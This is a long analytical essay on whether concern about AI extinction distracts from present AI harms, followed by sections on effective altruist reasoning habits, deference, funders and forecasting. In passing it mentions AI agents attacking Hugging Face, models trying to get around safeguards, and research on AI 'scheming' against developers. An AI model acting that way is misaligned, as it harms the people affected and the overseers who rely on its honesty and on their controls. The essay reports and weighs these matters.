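Effective altruists usually compare AI catastrophe with problems such as malaria. AI ethics researchers, who study the harms that existing AI systems cause, compare it with those harms instead. Many of them think talk of extinction draws attention, talent and regulation away from people AI is hurting now. Philosophers call this the distraction argument.

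### The AI ethics case

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, named after their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, that the letter addressed none of the harm already happening. They accused AI companies of exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale and concentrating power. They wanted the people affected to have a say, such as immigrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering AI output.

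*AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by Alex Hanna and Bender in Scientific American, adds wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software.

Nobody has to estimate a probability to know that these harms are real. A man who spends a night in jail because face recognition software misidentified him has been harmed whether or not AI ever threatens humanity. The harms also fall mostly on people who already have little power. Bristow and colleagues point out that AI ethics researchers tend to prioritize the worst off, while AI safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including future generations'. Margaret Mitchell, one of Gebru's co-authors, told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege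 that some of us don't have".

Talk of extinction could make present harms worse in several ways. Regulators who spend time on rules for machines that don't exist yet have less time for face recognition. A company that warns its product might end the world is also advertising how powerful the product is. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that AI's boosters and those who warn of extinction both reinforce the image of AI as supremely capable. And people who picture an AI with a will of its own may stop blaming the company that built it, which is why Gebru and her co-authors insist that the builders are accountable.

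Hanna and Bender compared language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" that can't reason, but an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which makes it harder to dismiss dangerous AI as a fantasy. The result doesn't weaken their complaint about present harms, since more capable systems can also be used to watch more people and replace more workers.

### What readers worry about

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether people care less about bias or job losses after reading extinction stories. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first (February 2024) had 3,000 Americans, the second (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third (June) had 4,800 Americans.

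One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing quality consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

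The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
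| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in concern about immediate harms in the second experiment, with a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The fall didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. Everywhere else, extinction headlines left concern about immediate harms unchanged or slightly higher. Participants in the third experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

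Participants read only five headlines, far fewer than people see over years of following the news, and answered immediately. Comparing them with people who read nothing also can't show what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about wrongful arrests. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

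The experiments also predate the alarm of September 2026. In November 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups, wrote that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation. They found that people became more concerned when campaigners talked about jobs, relationships and mental health. If warnings of extinction had so little effect on the public, they can't have crowded out much concern about present harms. That may no longer be true, since many Americans now tell pollsters that they fear catastrophe too.

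### What newspapers cover

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could count in more than one category.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
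| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. Even if every article that mentioned existential risk had replaced one about present harms, the loss would have been only about 7% of this coverage.

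The average may hide months when extinction dominated the news, such as the spring of 2023, and it gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item. An AI model sorted the articles, and in a test it put about 15% of the reported harms in a clearly wrong category. But the gap between 7% and 51% is too large for such errors to explain.

Environmental harm looks neglected. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it in 0.7% of articles and existential risk in 9.1%, while left-leaning outlets mentioned them in 2.4% and 6.8%. The outlets that wrote more about existential risk wrote less about the environment, but their politics could easily explain both.

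### Why a budget is different from a worry

People can become more worried about two problems at once, but a foundation can't give the same dollar to both. Suppose a Senate committee holds ten hearings on AI a year. After reading headlines about extinction, its members might rate their concern about discrimination 7 out of 10 instead of 6, yet still move three hearings from discrimination to loss of control. Or they might hold sixteen hearings and give discrimination more time than before. The members could answer Hoes and Gilardi's questions the same way in both cases.

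The distraction argument therefore depends on whether alarm about extinction increases the total effort on AI, and on what loses out if it does. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise accepts the experiments as evidence that such alarm does not distract individual readers from present harms, but says they do not settle whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

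The most direct evidence on funding is several years old. *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023) compares grants to AI ethics groups before and after extinction became a major news story in spring 2023. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford also increased its yearly support for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute from about $330,000 to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, without saying when they would spend it.

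So these groups didn't lose their main funders when extinction became a popular subject. Grunewald acknowledges that foundations can take longer than a few months to change their priorities. Funding for AI safety has also grown considerably since then. In 2025 alone, Coefficient Giving committed more to it than the minimum total that the ten philanthropies pledged.

That imbalance gives safety groups more staff and influence, but it doesn't show that they took money from AI ethics. Coefficient Giving's donors might otherwise have paid for bed nets or farm animal welfare, and then AI ethics would have lost no funding. The crowding-out argument is stronger against a foundation that has a fixed budget for AI and moves money from work on discrimination to work on extinction risk. A comparison of such foundations' grants and rejected applications before and after 2023 would be good evidence, but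 nobody seems to have published one.

Someone who works full-time on AI safety can't also work full-time on AI ethics. Bristow and colleagues report that AI ethics researchers see the safety side as better at recruiting college students and at getting sympathisers into influential positions. AI ethics loses only the recruits who would otherwise have worked on it, such as a student who would have audited hiring software rather than built chatbots.

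Safety research does not appear to outweigh ethics research at major conferences. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the computer scientists Roytburg and Miller (2025) found 2,874 papers on safety alone and 2,959 on ethics alone at twelve such conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their count leaves out preprints and company reports, where safety researchers publish much of their work. It also can't show how many ethics papers there would have been without the interest in safety.

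Some present harms may be neglected for reasons unrelated to concern about extinction. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that the leading AI companies' initiatives and the technical literature overlook addiction and the loss of mental skills. Companies that profit when people use chatbots for hours have a financial reason to overlook those problems.

### What legislators did

The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 offers some support for the distraction argument. Of its four roundtables on risks, Grunewald counts three on subjects related to existential risk and one on democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers replied that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee sided with the critics.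 The committee didn't rule out catastrophe, but it warned that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material.

American politicians kept working on present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump later revoked, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. Introducing a bill takes little effort, so the order is better evidence of this work than the bills are.

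In their May 2026 podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI". Sanders couldn't spend the hour he gave to the panel on wage theft. But to show that the panel distracted him from present harms, a critic would need to know what he would otherwise have done with the time, which might have had nothing to do with AI.

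### Swoboda and colleagues on the distraction argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument formally. Its first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets tech executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It leads AI companies to steer public debate towards future risks.
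4. It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if discussion of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

They think the argument fails mainly on causation. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Tech executives have influence because they have money and power, and executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played risks down. Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands. Google, for example, took an image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

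They also reject the second premise, because attention isn't always zero-sum. Worry about extinction can make politicians more willing to regulate AI in general. They concede that there could be "some" distraction. For example, a rule requiring companies to remove bias from their training data might do nothing to stop an AI from escaping control, so legislators may have to choose which problem to tackle first.

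Swoboda and colleagues' objections work well against the claim that talk of extinction caused the AI boom. They are weaker against a more modest claim, because the argument as they state it needs all four effects, while a critic needs only one. It would be enough, for example, if a committee had cancelled a hearing on hiring software to hold one on superintelligence. The California bills show that legislators still acted on present harms, but don't show whether they would otherwise have done more. Swoboda and colleagues also rely on Grunewald for much of their evidence about attention and funding, and one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

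Grunewald came to think that the debate about distraction wasn't very important, because people would stop disagreeing about it if they agreed on the risks. That is mostly right. Every hour a senator spends on AI catastrophe is wasted if the chance of it is close to zero, but few people would call that hour a distraction if the chance is 10%. Bristow and colleagues similarly trace much of the quarrel to different beliefs about whether anyone will build AI that people can't control. But agreement on the odds wouldn't settle everything, since someone who accepts 10% may still think that laws against discrimination have a better chance of working than efforts to prevent catastrophe.

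### Where the two fields want the same rules

AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations among researchers with at least two papers stayed within one field. The two groups also rarely argue in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used an AI model to classify 3,555 papers, checked some of its work by hand, and found that 95.4% didn't seriously engage with the other field. Only 32 papers set out to discredit the other field, and most of those came from AI ethics.

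Yet the fields support several of the same rules. The signers of the pause letter asked for audits and for liability when AI causes harm. Gebru and her co-authors, who attacked the letter, wanted builders to be accountable for what their systems produce and to disclose their training data. Both groups wanted companies to mark synthetic media.

Audits, incident reporting and liability can each address both present harms and catastrophic risks. An outside inspector with access to a model could test whether it rates equally qualified job applicants differently by race and whether it tries to get around its safeguards. Incident reporting could cover both a wrongful arrest and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent either kind of harm, although no court could make it pay damages after human extinction.

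The overlap hasn't produced much joint work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at papers that try to connect AI safety and AI ethics, and found that 13 of the 38 from safety discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reporting, compared with 1 of the 21 from ethics.

They could also disagree about who should have to report. Someone worried about catastrophe may want reports only from the few companies that train the most powerful models. That rule would miss a small firm whose software wrongly rejects thousands of tenants, or a police department that misuses face recognition. Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto, saying the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as harmful.

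Some groups that focus on present harms now accept part of the safety agenda. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to giving AGI outsized attention, because highly capable models already need governing. In November 2026 Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointed to established methods of risk assessment. A campaigner who thinks extinction is likely wouldn't accept that distinction, but could still support using those methods.

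Safety measures can also work against fairness. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models can bias the models against marginalised groups. They suggest studying how the two fields' safeguards interact and who is harmed when they conflict.

The sharpest disagreement over policy is about who should control powerful AI. Many safety researchers worry that if a company publishes a model for anyone to download and modify, criminals can remove its safeguards and the company can't take it back. Many AI ethics researchers worry more about leaving the technology to a few rich companies that can change their terms or prices whenever they like. Some papers that try to connect the two fields propose compromises, such as releasing a model in stages and deciding at each stage who gets access.

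## Whether the community's habits of reasoning correct its errors

AI safety researchers rarely engage with AI ethics researchers, so people who already worry about AI catastrophe do much of the work of checking claims about it. Effective altruists know that such a group can talk itself into a mistake. They try to prevent this by putting numbers on their beliefs, announcing when they change their minds, making bets, posting their work where anyone can challenge it, and paying people to criticise them.

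### Numbers, updates and bets

If a forecaster calls AI catastrophe "a real possibility", one reader may take that to mean 1% and another 40%, and the forecaster can claim to have been right whatever happens. A numerical credence, the probability someone assigns to a claim, avoids both problems. In *Broad Timelines*, for example, a forecaster gives roughly a 25% chance that AI will be doing all AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The forecaster adds that other experts' views don't lengthen these estimates by much, so readers can tell how little of the forecast comes from deference.

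People repeat an estimate more readily than the reasoning behind it. If one person spends a year arriving at "10%" and another spends ten minutes, nobody can tell the difference from the figure alone. *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards*, an academic review, found that people who study these risks often cite estimates made by applying a method badly, even when better estimates exist.

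Publicly revising an estimate is supposed to stop people from defending an old view to protect their reputation. Carlsmith did this in a note raising his estimate, and 80,000 Hours did it by changing its date for AGI. But small revisions can look like open-mindedness. Someone who moves from 10% to 12% and then to 9% keeps updating, but may never ask whether the method that produced the 10% was any good.

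Bets make careless confidence expensive, but they work badly for extinction because anyone who bet on it couldn't collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by paying Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. For Yudkowsky, this is equivalent to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which a person might accept without expecting AI to kill anyone. Bets on what AI will be able to do next year are more informative.

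### Garfinkel's audit of the early arguments

By 2018 Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority and 80,000 Hours had ranked it first, but hardly anyone had tried to refute the argument in writing. Ben Garfinkel, who later put the risk at 0.4% in his review of Carlsmith's report, pointed this out in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an EA conference in London. The published case for an AI accident that ends civilisation came mostly from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, and most of it predated big changes in how researchers build AI.

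In the usual story, one AI suddenly became far more capable than anything else and then received a simple goal, such as making paperclips. Garfinkel noted that machine learning works roughly the other way round. Developers first choose a goal or a way of giving feedback, and the system becomes more capable as it trains. Another assumption in the story was that human wishes are too subtle to teach to a machine, but machines had already learned to recognise faces, which nobody can define precisely either.

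He also doubted that an important technology necessarily gives people much influence over the future. An Englishman in 1780 who saw the industrial revolution coming would have had little idea how to make it turn out better for people today.

Garfinkel still thought AI safety was more promising than most other work, partly because probably fewer than a hundred people were doing it. But he complained that effective altruists had made a large bet without examining it properly. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a sympathetic reply, agreed: "We have no good critics." Prominent sceptics in machine learning, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought the arguments were so obviously wrong that they didn't spend time rebutting them in detail.

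Two years later, 80,000 Hours gave Garfinkel a much longer hearing in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview of more than two and a half hours. A member of an AI safety reading group replied with 80 minutes of video, described in *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*. So the community publicised the criticism and argued with it, but only after many people had chosen careers based on the original case.

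Garfinkel suggested one warning sign, "justification drift". If a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing, the reasons may not be what drives the interest. The reasons have changed since then. Carlsmith's six premises, for instance, don't require a single system to leap ahead of the others. That could be drift, but good researchers also replace weak arguments with better ones. It would be more suspicious if nobody had become less worried while the old arguments looked weak and the new ones were still unwritten. Garfinkel found that many worried people had unpublished reasons of their own. These might explain why their concern held steady, but outsiders couldn't check them.

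### Ten people who read one report

Most people who give a figure for AI risk have adopted it from people they trust rather than working it out themselves. This deference is often sensible, since nobody has time to check everything, but it makes agreement easy to mistake for independent confirmation.

Suppose you and ten well-informed people all think the chance of catastrophe is 2%, and later each of the ten tells you that their estimate is now 10%. Your conclusion should depend on why they changed their minds. If each found separate evidence, you should combine it all. Each piece raised the odds from 1:49 to 1:9, so each multiplies the odds by about 5.4.

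| Separate pieces of evidence behind the ten reports | What your estimate should be |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 10 | over 99.99% |

If all ten read the same report and believed it, you have only one piece of evidence, and your estimate should be about 10%. It could be slightly higher if they looked hard for mistakes and found none. People don't do this calculation in conversation, but those who hear the same figure from ten colleagues tend to feel surer of it than those who hear it once.

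*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a forum post, suggests that the community's beliefs about timelines might all come from the same ten or so people. One commenter recalls that in 2018 more than a dozen people said AI was about to pass a particular threshold. When the commenter asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. The commenter traced the prediction back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the people who repeated his prediction had added almost nothing to it.

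The post led to a survey, *Deference on AI timelines*, which 91 forum users answered in October 2022. Asked whom they deferred to, respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra had written a long report estimating when transformative AI would arrive by comparing the computing power needed to train it with that of the brain. Karnofsky, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo came next. The organisers treated Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano as one cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions, so a person who deferred to all three had fewer than three independent opinions.

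The respondents were volunteers, and they may have exaggerated their independence because the community admires people who form their own views. In *Did people say why they deferred to these people?*, a forum user admits that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's forecasts have strongly influenced even the views that feel like the user's own.

Asking for arguments instead of numbers helps less than one might expect. Someone who gives three technical reasons why AI will arrive soon has chosen those reasons and may have left out the ones on the other side, yet the listener may think they are judging the evidence for themselves. Another commenter on the original post warns about "anti-deference", in which members become more confident that AI progress will be fast after hearing a well-known sceptic such as Gary Marcus doubt it.

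The post proposes an easy remedy, which is for people who give a date to also say whose date it is, so that listeners can count Cotra's once instead of ten times. That would fix the counting, but everyone who relied on Cotra's report would still share any error in it.

### What a dominant funder adds

Concentrated funding can make one opinion look like several. If a large foundation accepts a report's 10% estimate and funds four organisations whose work assumes it, a student may think that five groups have reached the same conclusion independently.

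Dependence on one foundation can also hide disagreement. Suppose 20 researchers depend on that foundation and eight of them doubt the estimate. If six of the eight keep quiet for fear of losing their grants, the public hears from 12 supporters and two doubters. One in seven researchers then appears to doubt the estimate, when two in five actually do. This can happen even if the foundation punishes no one and doesn't know that anyone is keeping quiet.

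Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp say that something like this happened to them. They worked at the two best-known university centres for existential risk, in Oxford and Cambridge, when they wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021). It argues that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates their field. They mean a combination of transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the most happiness in it. Cremer and Kemp (2024) wrote in a later book chapter that few people hold all three beliefs, and that in one survey fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted even the broader idea that only consequences matter.

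Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the field's methods is more relevant to AI forecasts. Researchers tend to list separate threats and estimate a probability for each. Specialists in natural disasters learned to pay as much attention to how vulnerable people are, because a moderate earthquake can kill thousands in a city with weak buildings. Cremer and Kemp also worry about "response risk", the chance that measures against a catastrophe do serious harm. They want the field to use a wider range of methods and to let ordinary citizens help decide which risks are worth taking.

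When the paper came out, Cremer wrote on the EA Forum that it had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom she and Kemp had picked because they expected them to disagree. She said that many effective altruists gave careful, friendly criticism, but that others, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders such as Open Philanthropy. She and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators over the paper, she said, and some people had thanked them in private for saying what they wouldn't dare to say themselves.

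Cremer's account shows that some researchers believed a funder might retaliate, which is enough to keep people quiet. It doesn't show that any funder did, because it names nobody and Cremer didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified. MacAskill replied in the same discussion that he was sorry about the experience, and offered to help fund in-depth criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. The offer was generous, but it meant critics would depend on money from the movement they were criticising.

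### "Doing EA Better"

About ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, published a much broader attack in January 2023, the 20,000-plus-word "Doing EA Better". They stayed anonymous because they thought they would lose jobs and grants if they gave their names.

The critics' main argument is that effective altruists try to correct errors by training individuals to think clearly, when the make-up of the group matters more because similar people tend to miss the same things. They describe the movement as homogeneous, hierarchical and insular. In their account, the typical member is a white man in his twenties or thirties who studied philosophy or a technical subject at an elite university. He trusts a few leaders he regards as brilliant, and he reads their blog posts instead of the academic literature on disasters or technology.

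They also argue that the movement rewards shallow criticism and resists deep criticism. A shallow critic might find a mistake in a cost-effectiveness model and suggest a better figure. A deep critic might say that the model is the wrong tool, or that a powerful person in the movement has bad judgement.

Critics have a good example in the 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism. One pseudonymous entry warned that the movement had a blind spot about conflicts of interest and ran ethical and political risks by taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires like Sam Bankman-Fried. The entry won nothing, and Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed a few months later. It hadn't predicted fraud, but it had pointed the movement towards the right problem at the right time. Tyler Cowen said afterwards that hardly anyone at the Future Fund had foreseen the threat to the fund itself, and he took this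 as a reason to doubt their predictions about existential risk. That comparison is a little unfair, since detecting one man's crime takes different skills from forecasting a technology, and professional investors missed the fraud too.

Research on groups partly supports the critique. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024) lists herding, deference and giving too little weight to dissent among the ways groups go wrong. It also cites work in which small groups beat both talented individuals and large crowds, so a small community doesn't necessarily reason badly. The study uses a logic puzzle, where one person who sees the answer can show the others why it is right. Nobody can prove an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe in this way, so a group can more easily settle on a wrong figure and keep it.

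### Sociologists look at AI safety

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues treat the field as an "epistemic community", a group with its own shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine how it sustains itself through four activities: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

One account begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence* there, finds the forums, and takes a job at an AI company. In the evenings the student reads safety papers on the same forums. At each stage the student meets people who went through the earlier ones, so the activities that recruit new members also teach them what counts as good evidence. Prize contests can bring in criticism, but they can likewise bring in newcomers who learn which sorts of argument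 win.

Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth, so their work can't show whether AI safety is unusually closed. Roytburg and Miller's count of conference papers allows a rough comparison. Safety specialists accounted for 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations, and ethics specialists for 68.2% of ethics researchers'. Researchers in the two fields therefore collaborate within their own field at similar rates. Contact between the fields also depends on very few people, since 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the links.

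*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) examined what researchers accept as evidence, surveying 93 specialists from across AI safety and ethics and interviewing 17. The specialists disagreed about research that collects data directly from people, such as interviews and behavioural experiments, largely because many were unfamiliar with it or thought it didn't fit how they produce knowledge. This could be a gap in AI safety, where claims about how companies, governments and users will behave often matter as much as claims about machines.

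### Paying people to disagree

The best evidence for the defence is that effective altruist funders have offered large sums to anyone who could show they were wrong about AI. The Future Fund (2022) announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for analysis that shifted its basic assumptions, with the most money for large changes in its probabilities or timelines. Tying the prizes to changed beliefs was a clever design because judges couldn't reward an essay just for being well written. But the fund itself would have judged whether its beliefs had changed, and it collapsed with FTX that November.

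Open Philanthropy (2023) then ran a smaller successor, with $225,000 for six winners, partly to encourage people who had started work for the first contest to publish it. It drew 135 submissions (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

One of the first prizes, worth $50,000, went to an essay arguing from interest rates that investors don't expect transformative AI soon. If investors thought AI was about to make everyone rich, or kill everyone, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates would rise. Rates weren't high enough to suggest investors believed either. The argument is valuable partly because it uses evidence from outside the community, although investors can be wrong.

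Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists debated existential risks. It called the tournament the best recent challenge to its own views on AI. It had already recommended grants of $6.3 million to the institute over three years. This funding is hard to reconcile with the idea that Open Philanthropy only pays people who agree with it.

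### Whether criticism changed a decision

After the winners' announcement, a reader asked whether any entry had changed a judge's estimates. The organiser had already said that he wouldn't interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton" (recorded in the forum discussion). He explained that the judges had looked for the best challenges, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical than the judges.

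That answer could mean that the judges already knew the arguments and had allowed for them, in which case a good essay shouldn't have moved them much. It could also mean that they admired the essays without taking them seriously. An outsider could more easily tell which was true if the funder said before a contest which grants it would cut should its estimate fall below a certain figure.

Even persuading a judge might not have changed any grants. To match the malaria charities' cost-effectiveness, $1 billion must remove about 1/3,300 of a 10% risk, or 1/1,700 of a 5% risk. Nobody can measure either effect, so a funder could halve its risk estimate in response to a critic and keep its budget the same. Critics would have a better chance of changing decisions if they disputed the claim that the money reduces the risk, but the contests were mainly about timelines and the level of risk.

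The well-known changes of mind at the funder were towards AI as a cause, which Karnofsky and Berger both came to support after early doubts. Rapid progress in AI may well justify this shift, and a shift away from AI during these years would have been hard to defend. But these cases show that effective altruists can overcome their scepticism, not that the movement could give up a cause that now employs many of its members.

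The habits have a better record with smaller errors. When readers found mistakes in the data behind *Historical EA funding data*, its author withdrew the claim that total funding was falling. In November 2025 a forum user published *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) AI survey, days after the institute had presented the results on the same forum, whereas a journal might have taken months to publish the objection. The survey had asked what percentage of a panel would later say that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, but the institute reported the answers as the probability of each outcome, which is a different quantity. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 60% of the vote thinks the candidate is almost certain to win, not 60% likely to.

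### Forum posts, journals and rival labs

Speed is the main reason AI safety researchers prefer forums and preprints. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science also has serious faults. Reviewers do difficult work for no pay, and so many of them now have ChatGPT do it that a leading conference has condemned the practice.

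Journal editors can send a paper to someone who dislikes it, and the author has to answer, whereas forum readers choose what to read and their votes decide what others see. *From Paperclips to Bombs* describes how LessWrong's moderators check every newcomer's first contribution and how votes there carry different weights. The EA Forum works similarly. "Doing EA Better" points out that two established members can push a comment's score below zero even if 13 newer members upvoted it, and that the forum hides comments whose scores fall far enough. This keeps out a lot of rubbish, but it also gives the most power over objections to the people most invested in the prevailing view.

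Transformer reports that new members of the AI Alignment Forum must first win the trust of existing ones, and that working on alignment for a living isn't enough. The AI professor David Krueger once asked researchers outside universities why they didn't submit to conferences. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. One result is wasted effort. Language researchers complain that newcomers who study the insides of AI models keep rediscovering methods that academics have already published.

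Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, yet it published a long article about how Coefficient and its circle dominate the field, and disclosed the connection. At least one grantee evidently felt free to publish such an article about its funder.

Moving to journals wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie did the coding alone. The study also has no matching sample from the rest of AI research, where independent checks may be just as rare. Still, the results suggest that alignment researchers are better at acknowledging limitations than at getting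 others to test their claims.

Established sciences can also be vulnerable to groupthink. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, argues that the physicists who judged the danger were highly vulnerable to groupthink because they belonged to a close-knit group, had leaders who already wanted the project to go ahead, and were insulated from outside opinion. All three conditions can apply to AI safety, but its researchers have more reason to find a danger than to dismiss one.

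The closest academic parallel may be the attempt to teach apes language. Researchers in the 1970s badly wanted their animals to talk, and many read too much into a few striking signs. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could make sentences, but he changed his mind after reviewing the videotapes, which showed that Nim was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts. A paper quoted in Transformer warns that studies of "scheming", in which AI models seem to deceive their developers, could repeat the ape researchers' mistake because a small circle of worried authors writes most of them. AI safety researchers can make such errors easier to correct by publishing complete records of their experiments, including the runs in which the model did nothing alarming.

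## How the community's forecasts have fared

Events can correct a community's errors whether or not it welcomes criticism. Anyone can now compare forecasts made in 2022 about what AI would be able to do by 2025 with what happened. Nobody can score forecasts of extinction this way, because no one would be left to score them if it happened, and survival is only weak evidence about which forecaster was better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 25% chance of extinction by 2050 and another gives 2%. If humanity survives, the first will have given that outcome 75% and the second 98%, so the result favours the second by only about 1.3 to 1.

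Forecasts of AI catastrophe differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Dario Amodei's 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades with experts' 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. The second figure covers more than extinction, so the gap on extinction alone is wider. Forecasts of AI capabilities have a track record, but people dispute how relevant it is to forecasts of catastrophe.

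### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, had already tried to close such gaps. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that both groups had some claim to knowledge of humanity's future, the experts because they knew the subjects and the superforecasters because their past forecasts had been accurate.

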